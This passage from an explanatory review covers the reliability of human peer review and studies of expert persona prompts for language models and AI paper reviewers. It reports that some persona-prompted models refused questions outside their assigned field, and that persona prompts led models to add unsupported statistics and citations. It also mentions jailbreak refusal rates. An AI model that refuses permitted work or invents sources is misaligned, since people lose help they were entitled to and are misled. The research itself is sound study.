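| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

If each committee in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but a different set of reviewers would still have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

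Many of these papers could have gone either way. Area chairs had marked some decisions as borderline, meaning they were open to change. If a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, the split rate for 2021 drops to 16.0%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, area chairs said the paper was borderline and the committees hadn't really disagreed. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in 7%, they thought the other committee was right.

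Some splits occurred because one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier work that was too similar, but these seem to have been a minority. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for that reason, and the committees argued over whether two more had fatal flaws. That is six of the 203 split decisions, although a problem can be serious without being fatal.

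The scores from 2014 also fit the Norwegian results. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in those scores into what reviewers of a paper share (1.28), each reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and one reviewer's opinion of one paper (1.27). Leniency makes up about a sixth of the variance that reviewers don't share, which is more than in Norway but far less than individual opinion.

### How many reviewers a reliable score needs

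Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers reduces noise because it divides the reviewers' variance by k and leaves the variance between works unchanged. If the variance between works is 1 and the reviewers' variance is 3, a single score has an ICC of 0.25, the average of three scores has an ICC of 1/(1 + 3/3) = 0.5, and the average of nine has an ICC of 0.75.

The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the reliability of one review, the reliability of the average of k reviews is

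R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good. Setting R to 0.75 and solving for k gives k = 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up to a whole reviewer:

| Reliability of one review | Reliability of three averaged | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 15 |
| 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| 0.37 | 0.64 | 6 |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes that an early study found at the US National Science Foundation. The middle row comes from *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), which analysed 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The fund used an average of 2.8 reviewers per proposal, so its averaged ratings had a reliability of about 0.5. At the four Norwegian funders, the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and they would need 8 to 14 reviewers.

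Conference reviews are about as unreliable. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If each committee had three reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.29 for a single review in 2014. For 2021, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gets 0.26 if committees had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

Cortes and Lawrence's own estimate is higher. With leniency removed, their variances give 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50, which they consider consistent with the observed 0.55. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, and the same variances predict 0.75 for the averages of three. That prediction may be too high because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and move towards each other. Their shared opinion is then counted as a property of the paper, although a separate committee doesn't share it. Huang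 suspects the same problem in scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, where a model based on public reviews seems to overstate how consistent committees of four would be.

Adding reviewers also has diminishing returns. Huang estimates that going from two reviewers to four would reduce the rate of split decisions at ICLR by only 5 to 8 percentage points (from 30.3% to 24.2% in 2025).

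### Reliable scores can still be wrong

A reliability of 0.75 doesn't mean that the scores are 75% correct, because the formula counts everything the reviewers share, including their mistakes, as information about the work. Averaging the scores doesn't remove those shared mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but worthless.

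Reliability also depends on how much the works differ. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder, agreed most closely in their scores, yet the funder had the lowest ICC. Its applications received such similar scores that even small disagreements between reviewers were large compared with the differences between applications.

Training can improve agreement without improving reviewers' ability to find flaws. In *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), 75 public health professors matched short descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, to scores on the NIH's nine-point scale. An 11-minute video about the scale raised the ICC from 0.61 to 0.89 and correct answers from 35% to 74%. The video taught the professors what the numbers mean, but the descriptions already stated how serious the weaknesses were, and nobody had to find one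 in a real proposal.

Agreement among AI reviewers may be equally uninformative. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of models agreed with each other more than human committees did, but this would also happen if the models shared the same blind spots.

### Same score, different flaws

Two hypothetical panels review the astrophysics paper. On the first, all three reviewers give it 4 out of 10, but each has noticed a different flaw: the 140 galaxies, a discredited way of measuring distances, and a miscalculated percentage. On the second, the scores are 3, 5 and 8, but all three reviewers have noticed only the galaxies. The panel whose scores agree perfectly has found three times as many flaws as the panel whose scores hardly agree.

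Researchers have to compare reviewers' comments instead of their scores to see what real panels cover. Fiske and Fogg reported in 1990 that two independent reviews of a paper typically had no critical point in common. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. They used a language model to split 2,319 reviews into separate claims and match those that made the same point.

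Only 34.3% of the reviewers' claims had a match in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the distinct issues came from a single reviewer. This is how coverage grew as Liu and colleagues added reviewers at random:

| Reviewers | Share of a paper's observed issues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 6 | 83% |

Each paper had about eight reviewers. If no two of them had raised the same issue, one reviewer would have covered roughly 13% of all the issues raised, and six would have covered about 77%. The real figures are close to these, so the reviewers overlapped very little.

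Not all of these issues are flaws, however. Liu and colleagues had a model check the claims about 101 of the papers, and the papers contradicted 18.2% of the claims they could settle. That figure may be too high because the model checked final versions, and authors could have added something that a reviewer had rightly called missing. A paper's full list of flaws is also unknown, and the table omits any that every reviewer missed, so covering 83% of the issues that eight people raised is much easier than covering 83% of the flaws.

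Claims that both committees made were no more likely to be correct than claims that only one made. This is surprising, because if reviewers made mistakes independently, two of them would seldom make the same one, and repeated claims should be more trustworthy. Reviewers seem to share some false criticisms, perhaps because the same unclear passage misleads them. The result relies on a model to match the claims and check the facts, but it is a reason to be careful about treating agreement as confirmation.

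### What three reviewers catch together

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know which ones reviewers should find. The BMJ's reviewers found about 28.7% of the major errors in the first test paper. What share would at least one reviewer report on a panel of three such reviewers?

If three reviewers each have a 28.7% chance of catching an error, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is (1 − 0.287)³, or about 36%. The panel would therefore catch about 64% of errors.

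Real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching an easy error and a 7.4% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 28.7% of errors on average. The panel catches 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the easy errors but only 1 − 0.926³ = 20.6% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. If instead all three reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the panel catches 28.7%, the same as one reviewer.

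| Reviewers | Independent misses | Half easy, half hard | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% | 29% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% | 29% |

The reviewers in the middle column never influence each other, but their misses are still correlated because they struggle with the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for two reviewers who both accept a false claim gives a correlation of about 0.22. Even with this modest correlation, ten reviewers together miss almost a quarter of the errors, nearly all of them hard.

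Reviewers who divide up the work can also find more errors together than they would if their catches were statistically independent. Three people who each catch 28.7% of the errors, and never the same one, would find 86% together. This is probably why the statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica* helped. But extra reviewers add little if none of them makes the necessary check, which seems to have happened with the journals' reviewers in Chauvin's study.

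False alarms accumulate too. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound statements, the panel flags 27% of them. Accepting only flaws that at least two reviewers report cuts false alarms to about 3%, but if misses are independent, detection falls to 20%, which is worse than using one reviewer. Majority voting works badly here because it relies on each voter usually being right, and each reviewer usually misses any given flaw.

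Conferences seem to apply such a rule informally. Liu and colleagues compared the reviews with the notes in which area chairs explained their decisions. An issue appeared in the note 5.7% of the time if one reviewer had raised it, 27.1% if two had, and 56.5% if three or more had. Whether the issue was correct made no difference. Area chairs have good reasons to leave out minor points, but they could also leave out a fatal flaw that only one reviewer noticed.

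### Noise to remove or variety to keep

Hesselberg and colleagues compare a panel to a thermometer, which is still useful if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, whatever the reason. A funder has a similar problem if a different set of reviewers would change its decisions, and an applicant who loses out isn't helped by the reviewers having interesting reasons to disagree.

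They also accept that some disagreement is healthy, since reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch what the others miss. Cortes and Lawrence add that if a conference is going to make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be better. An unusual paper that one committee misjudges then has a chance elsewhere, whereas a consistent prejudice would shut it out everywhere.

Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of a panel. A funder that needs one number should want its reviewers to agree on what the scale means, and should average enough scores to cancel the noise. Someone who wants to know what is wrong with a paper should want the reviewers to check different things, and should read every comment instead of averaging the scores. If one reviewer finds a fatal flaw and gives the paper 2 while two others give it 7, the average of 5.3 hides the flaw, which is the most useful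 thing the panel found.

Even for finding flaws, disagreement is useful only when reviewers make different correct findings. A comment that only one reviewer makes may be a discovery or a misreading, and somebody has to check which. Reviewers who split over a borderline paper, as many did at NeurIPS, may have found the same flaws, so differences in scores don't measure differences in correct findings.

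A shared checklist involves a similar trade-off. Liu and colleagues describe a panel's error as

variance / k + bias²,

where the variance is the noise in one reviewer's score and the bias is what the checklist adds by steering everyone towards the same points. More reviewers reduce only the noise. In simulations with AI reviewers on 30 NeurIPS papers, a checklist drawn from past reviews lowered the error of a single reviewer from 0.82 to 0.21. But reviewers without a checklist caught up once there were about ten of them, because their errors averaged out and the checklist's bias didn't. The simulations measured error against the average score of many reviewers without a checklist, so they show that checklists make small panels more consistent, not that they uncover more flaws.

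In a small test, 20 people ranked NeurIPS papers in sets of three. Without help, they ordered 48% of pairs differently from the conference, about as often as by guessing. With a checklist that a model had already filled in, they did so for 22%. So for a small panel, the noise that a shared procedure removes can easily outweigh the bias it adds. A user who also wants wide coverage could give each reviewer a different part of the checklist.

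### What different personas would have to change

A panel of personas can catch more errors than one reviewer if each persona is better at detecting errors, though the evidence on credentials gives little reason to expect this. It can also catch more if the personas lead copies of the model to miss different errors. For example, a "statistician" who checks the percentages and an "astrophysicist" who checks the distance method would cover more together than two general reviewers. But if both personas read the paper in the same way and only write about it differently, the second review adds little.

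To find out which happens, researchers could plant errors in papers and compare a panel of personas with the same number of runs of the same model without personas. A single run without personas would be too weak a comparison, because chance differences between runs already let several runs catch more errors than one. They would count the errors that at least one member reports, the whole panel's false alarms, and how often members miss the same error.

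Giving the members of an AI panel different personas should therefore help only if it makes them less likely to miss the same errors. Differences in their scores or tone are not evidence that it does. A finding that the panels whose scores differed most reliably caught the most planted errors, at the same rate of false alarms, would count against this prediction.

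## Expert personas tested on questions with known answers

Peer review evidence suggests that telling a model it is an expert should do little to help it find flaws. Researchers have also tested expert personas on models directly, mostly with exam questions. Exams have answer keys, so a persona that brings out knowledge the model doesn't otherwise use should raise its score.

### Early gains and the first large test

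*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 invent an ideal expert for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones. It preferred the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23%.

A judge can prefer an answer that is no more accurate. The expert answers were 28% longer, and judge models tend to reward length. The personas also included details about the topic. The one for "Describe the structure of an atom" mentioned the nucleus, the electron shells and the forces inside the atom, and the expert's answer then covered those forces, which the ordinary answer had left out. A persona like that partly outlines the answer, so it is closer to a structured prompt. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried to replicate the benefit by measuring accuracy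 on reasoning problems instead, and found an average gain of 1%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, did measure accuracy, and found large gains. They told an early version of ChatGPT that it was an excellent maths teacher and the user was its student. They also put an enthusiastic reply from the "teacher" into the conversation before asking each question. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. They then tried other roles:

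| Role | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No role | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Maths rookie | 45.3% |

The farmer persona produced about three fifths of the teacher persona's gain and did almost as well as the mathematician persona, so expertise in mathematics can't explain most of the improvement. Kong and colleagues think role-play leads the model to reason step by step. Their largest gains support this, because they came on puzzles where the model normally answered without showing any reasoning. On one type of puzzle, joining the last letters of several words, the role raised accuracy from 23.8% to 84.2%, while the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised it to 53.2%.

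The wording of the role also affected accuracy. A plain "you are a math teacher" scored 57.1% on AQuA. Adding one cheerful sentence about the wonders of mathematics to the teacher's reply raised the score from 61.4% to 63.8%. The researchers compared these versions on the same questions they used to report the gain, so part of the gain may be luck.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) reported the first large negative result in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, on nine open models with 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects such as law and physics. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without a role. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that didn't.

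For most questions, at least one role led to the right answer, and choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised the score considerably. Luck alone would produce part of this effect. Someone who guesses at random ten times on a question with four options will be right at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and Zheng and colleagues had 162 roles to choose from. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

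### Experts and toddlers at Wharton

In December 2025, Savir Basil and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published *Playing Pretend*, which tested personas on harder questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, six models answered nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly difficult ones from another, in science, engineering and law. Some prompts asked the model to act as an expert in the question's subject, others as an expert in a different subject, and others as a layperson or a child.

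The expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy. The few gains were small and limited to particular models, and even matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Personas with less knowledge often lowered accuracy, and a "toddler" persona did so in four of the six models.

The wrong kind of expert sometimes lowered accuracy too, partly because some models refused to answer questions outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. If a model is right 60% of the time when it answers but refuses 10 questions out of 25, its score falls to 36%, even though the answers it gives are as accurate as before. A reviewer persona could cause the same problem. A model playing an astrophysicist might refuse to assess the statistics in the galaxy paper because it treats them as outside its field.

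A persona that has no effect can easily seem to help by chance. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says that a model may get a hard question right only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. A user who adds a persona and then gets a better answer may have been lucky on the second attempt.

### Lower exam scores and more refusals

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that the effect of expert personas depends on the task. In their account, personas make it harder for models to recall facts but strengthen habits learned in post-training, such as following a format, adopting a tone and refusing harmful requests. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

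In one example, they asked a small model for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only a double one falls short, and answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that fall short.

The size of the loss on MMLU varied enormously between models:

| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Average of 12 personas |
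|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The largest losses probably occurred because the expert persona often kept the model from answering in the form that the scoring program expected, rather than because it interfered with memory. On the social science questions, the persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 77.3% to 21.8%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still score about 25%.

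Hu and colleagues also scored open-ended tasks from 1 to 10, with another model as the judge. In their main comparison, long expert personas raised writing scores and added 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, but lowered coding scores by 0.65 points. Extraction matters for reviewing because a reviewer has to find the numbers and claims in a paper before comparing them. But in the full results for five models, a matched expert persona raised the writing score in only one model and the extraction score in two. Mistral's extraction score fell from 8.98 to 6.25.

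The clearest benefit came from a persona called "Safety Monitor", which raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers from a model. This increase is like a rise in detection rate, and the result has the same limitation as the BMJ's training trial. Hu and colleagues report refusals only for harmful requests, so the persona may have made the model better at recognising them or just more inclined to refuse everything.

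Two of the models had lost their safety training when developers retrained them for reasoning. They refused almost nothing under any persona, including the Safety Monitor. A persona can strengthen a behavior that a model already has, but none of the personas could restore the refusals that these two models had lost.

### Names, colours and narrow specialities

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found much less harm from expert personas than Hu and colleagues did. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model, a persona such as "You are an expert in biology" made no significant difference in 55% to 92% of the tasks. In the rest, it helped more often than it hurt.

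Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 22 points on MMLU in Hu's experiment. In Luz de Araujo's experiment, the expert persona significantly lowered the model's accuracy in 11% of tasks and raised it in 18%. An expert persona can therefore seem to make the same model much less accurate or slightly more accurate, depending on the persona's wording, the questions and the scoring method.

Details irrelevant to the task also changed the results. The researchers told models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. The worst name or colour significantly lowered accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The worst of twelve names will do badly partly by chance, but a separate analysis of all the names and colours also found a significant average loss. Larger models were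 no more robust than smaller ones.

This makes small gains from expert personas harder to interpret. If a favourite colour can change a score, comparing one expert persona with one bare prompt can't show that expertise made the difference. The experiment also needs personas that are irrelevant to the task, like Kong's farmer. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) included another control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more across the 162 personas tested than across these paraphrases, so personas have some effect beyond that of rewording a prompt.

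### Where the largest gains come from

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues published a more favourable result in October 2026, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They told 20 models to use their knowledge as an expert in some field and think step by step, and they report gains of up to 44 percentage points over prompts without a role.

The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12b on AQuA, where adding the expert role to "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 23.2% to 67.3%. The role may have changed how the model laid out its answer more than how well it solved the problem, because the scoring program looked for a letter from A to E in the output. Without a role, the same model solved 86% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions that ask for a number. It is therefore unlikely to have been guessing at AQuA's algebra, even though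 its score without the role was little better than chance for five options.

The choice of role also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% on AQuA without a role and 82.7% with the role that had worked best for a smaller model on the same benchmark. With a role it chose itself, it scored 68.5%. A user checking a new paper has no answer key, so they can't find the best role by trying several. On GSM8K, roles made little difference for most models.

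*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests personas on questions about Igbo culture in a smaller experiment that separates the effect of having a persona from the effect of expertise. Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 10.4 points across ten personas. The professor persona added the most, 12.8 points, but even the least helpful persona added 8.1. Another model started at 93.2% and lost five or six points under every persona. For the strongest models, the choice of persona made almost no difference.

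### Whether the default holds anything back

The best argument for personas was that a prompt can shift a model's weight from writing as a novice to writing as an expert. Novice personas can help test this. In the invented example, the model succeeds 80% of the time when writing as an expert and 20% when writing as a novice. If it starts with equal weight on each, an expert persona raises its success rate as much as an equally strong novice persona lowers it. But if the weight on the expert is already 0.9, an expert persona can raise the success rate by at most 6 percentage points, while a novice persona that cuts the weight to 0.1 lowers it by 48.

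The results look much more like the second case. In the Wharton study, the toddler persona lowered accuracy in most models, while the expert personas rarely raised it. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the "uneducated" persona had the lowest average accuracy, and expert personas were at best slightly better than no persona. This suggests that models already answer exam questions about as well without a persona as they would with an expert one.

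However, a model told that it is a toddler may give a childish answer simply because it is following instructions, so the answer is weak evidence of how hard it tries the rest of the time. Newer models don't always follow such instructions. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), reasoning models given roles with little education still solved problems far beyond those roles. More detailed prompts with explicit limits reduced this in Gemma and Qwen models but hardly at all in OLMo. If a model told that it is in kindergarten can still do calculus, its ability doesn't depend much on its assigned role. That makes the harm from novice personas weaker evidence, and it also weakens the case for expert personas, which relies on the same mechanism.

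The asymmetry also doesn't show that the default uses everything the model knows. In Kong's tests, ChatGPT joined the last letters of words correctly far more often when it worked through them one at a time than it did by default. The default left some ability unused, but a step-by-step procedure could bring out much of it without an expert persona. Models that already reason before they answer have less unused ability of this kind, which may be why Meincke says that personas matter "less today" than when language models first came out.

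### Exam questions and open-ended work

Defenders of personas can fairly reply that answering exam questions differs from reviewing a paper. A multiple-choice question specifies what to consider, so it tests whether the model can recognize the right answer but not how well it chooses what to check. A persona could leave recognition unchanged while leading the model to check more of the paper.

Experiments with open-ended questions do show that personas change what a model writes about. The researchers behind *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions, with 38 expert roles to draw on. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The last column shows the results when a search followed by a language model picked the most suitable role for each question:

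| | No persona | General expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Average of all six scores | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The expert answers seemed deeper but were less clear and no more accurate. Roles did slightly better than the bare prompt on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and worse on requests for an explanation. But these ratings came from a judge, and an answer full of caveats and technical terms may seem deeper without containing more correct information.

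In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues tested more recent models on requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role. They ran each request with and without the role. One user asked for a plan and code for detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without the role, the model described a generic prediction program. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, it dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. A reviewer who raised points like these could catch flaws that a generic reading would miss.

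The researchers also gave both versions of each task the same simple rules, such as a set number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase, and used a program to check whether the model had followed them. These are the changes in percentage points when they added the persona:

| Model | Expert depth | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
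| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

The Qwen model in the table judged depth, but scores from three other companies' models also showed an overall gain. The evidence for the loss in rule-following is stronger because it doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and the loss occurred in all eight models tested. Longer answers don't explain the loss, which was largest for rules about the content of an answer.

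Putting "You are a world-class statistician" at the top of a structured prompt might therefore make the model less likely to carry out the checks that follow. The loss may not extend to those checks, though, because ending with a fixed phrase is a very different task from recomputing every total in a table.

With personas, models also gave more statistics, institutions and citations that nothing in the conversation supported, mainly because their answers were longer. In a review, an invented citation could raise a false objection that takes the author an afternoon to refute. The newest models in these experiments were available by May 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

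### How the predictions from peer review fare

Research on human reviewers predicted that prestige would barely help an AI reviewer and that naming a narrow speciality would help more. The exam results fit this prediction, although both effects are tiny. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared personas at three levels of specialisation, such as experts in mathematics, abstract algebra and group theory. Each step towards the narrower speciality raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. More education also helped on average, but the persona with a graduate education did worse than those with a college or high-school education. This resembles the finding that professors don't write better reviews than their juniors.

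Only indirect evidence supports the prediction that an expert persona alone would lead a model to catch few extra errors. Expert personas rarely help models choose more right answers on exams, which is consistent with the prediction. Testing whether they make models check more of a paper would require experiments with flawed papers.

The Safety Monitor is some evidence that telling a model what to be suspicious of changes its behaviour more than giving it an expert title does. The comparison isn't clean, because the name also indicates what to look for, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

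Exams are even weaker evidence about panels. Zheng's roles got different questions right, which a useful panel would need. But the study didn't compare them with 162 ordinary runs of the same model, which might also have got different questions right.

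## Persona prompts given to AI reviewers of conference papers

If expert personas help a model choose what to check, the benefit should show up in reviews of whole papers. Most of the experiments use submissions to ICLR because the conference publishes its reviews, which researchers can compare with AI reviews of the same papers.

### What an expert prompt changes in a review

In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, review more than 11,000 ICLR papers with a prompt based on the conference's ordinary instructions. For 600 of the papers, they also generated a review with an expert prompt, which specified the same sections but put more weight on the importance of the research, its contribution to theory, alternative explanations, robustness, and whether the claims matched the methods and evidence. Because the expert prompt listed expert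 reviewers' concerns instead of just assigning a persona, it lies somewhere between "You are a world-class researcher" and a structured prompt.

The team split the reviews into separate points and classified each one. A weakness counts as high-order if it concerns the paper's ideas, its awareness of its own limits or its place in the field, and not just its facts or procedures. Argument depth scores each weakness from 1 to 5 by the most advanced element of argument it contains. Some invented complaints about the galaxy paper show the levels:

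| Score | Most advanced element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare claim | The sample is too small. |
| 2 | Evidence | The table lists only 14 galaxies. |
| 3 | Reasoning that links the evidence to the claim | With 14 galaxies instead of 140, the standard error is about three times as large, so the trend may be noise. |
| 4 | Wider support for the reasoning | Larger surveys have failed to confirm trends from samples of this size. |
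| 5 | Reply to a counterargument | The authors may say that dwarf galaxies vary little, but the table shows that these vary a lot. |

These are the averages for the 600 papers:

| | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument depth | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Weaknesses that are high-order and also argued with reasons | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
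| Questions that point to a concrete revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt changed how the model argued much more than what it criticised. The model gave reasons for about three in ten of its high-order criticisms with the ordinary prompt and more than nine in ten with the expert prompt. But the share of high-order criticisms rose by only three percentage points, closing less than half of the gap with human reviewers, even though the expert prompt drew attention to importance and theory.

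The lists of weaknesses also seem to be shorter with the expert prompt, which produced about 7.6 weaknesses per paper, compared with an average of 13.5 for the ordinary prompt across the whole collection. The model may have merged several complaints into one longer argument, so it didn't necessarily find fewer problems, but nothing here suggests that it found more.

Nobody checked whether the criticisms were right, and a false objection is more persuasive and harder to refute when it comes with reasons. The complaint that scores 5 in the example would sound just as convincing if it were false and the table did list 140 galaxies.

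Gemma also labelled the reviews, including its own. When people checked 150 weaknesses, Gemma agreed with them only 65% of the time on whether a weakness contained reasoning, the lowest of the six measures checked. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B agreed with people 89% of the time, and most of the differences between human reviews and ordinary AI reviews remained when Qwen did the labelling or the reviewing. The large increase in argument depth is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

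Research on human reviewers predicted that an expert persona would uncover few extra flaws. Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with that prediction but can't confirm it, because the study had no answer key.

### Roles that change the score

A role can also change how highly a model rates papers. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 review machine learning papers as an undergraduate, a PhD student, a professor or a senior researcher at Google. They compared how often each model gave a paper 8 out of 10 ("accept, good paper") with and without these roles.

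Prompting Claude to act as an early-stage PhD student increased how often it gave a score of 8 by 57.7%, and prompting it to act as a professor increased this by 53.5%. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, in the industry expert role. No role produced an increase of more than 20.5% for DeepSeek. The same role can therefore make one model much more lenient and barely affect another. Seniority doesn't explain the changes, since the professor and student roles affected Claude almost equally.

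The comparison prompt also gave the model a role, calling it a "highly experienced" researcher and a "very strict reviewer", and warned it not to give uniformly high scores. The other four prompts left out that warning, which might partly explain the generous scores. The prompts also told the models what to emphasise. GPT-4o wrote more about scalability and real-world use as an industry expert, but the prompt had asked it to do so.

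Research on human reviewers predicts that rank should barely affect how well a reviewer finds flaws. Chen and colleagues show that roles can change scores a lot, but a user can't tell from a higher score whether the model found fewer flaws or gave them less weight.

Another of their experiments, which is more informative about structured prompts, varied the instructions but always told the model that it was an experienced reviewer of some kind. A style-only prompt asked for natural phrases such as "I might be missing...". A structure-only prompt required the model to cite a particular section, table, equation or experimental setting for every weakness.

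| | Ordinary prompt | Style only | Structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (references to the paper's content) | 15.0 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Actionability (suggestions that authors could carry out) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Faithfulness (claims supported by evidence) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The structure-only prompt required the same references that the specificity measure counts, so part of the gain only shows that the model followed the prompt. The drop in faithfulness resembles the extra false alarms that novices raised with COBPeer. In a separate check, however, a prompt combining structure and style reduced unsupported claims from 20.8% to 17.4%.

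Three people also rated reviews of 40 papers without knowing the source of each review. Human reviews averaged 7.1 out of 10, reviews from the ordinary prompt 5.4, and reviews from the combined prompt 6.7. The ordinary prompt called the model highly experienced and very strict, but its reviews still scored well below the human ones. The more detailed instructions in the combined prompt closed about three quarters of the gap. This supports the prediction that instructions help more than an expert title, although the raters judged insight and usefulness, not how many errors the reviews caught.

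### The theorist, the empiricist and the critic

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of personas on 1,963 ICLR papers, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each persona had a description of what to care about. The empiricist examines data, comparisons and statistics, the theorist examines the logic of the central ideas, and the pedagogical reviewer judges how clear the paper's explanations are. The critic looks for flaws, the permissive reviewer looks for strengths, and the default reviewer is neutral.

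The main test was whether a reviewer's verdict matched the conference's decision to accept or reject. The last column below is Youden's index, here the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts minus the share of rejected papers that it accepts:

| Reviewer | Verdicts that match | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% | 0.44 |
| Default | 70.6% | 0.43 |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% | 0.38 |
| Empiricist | 67.6% | 0.32 |
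| Critic | 53.6% | 0.00 |
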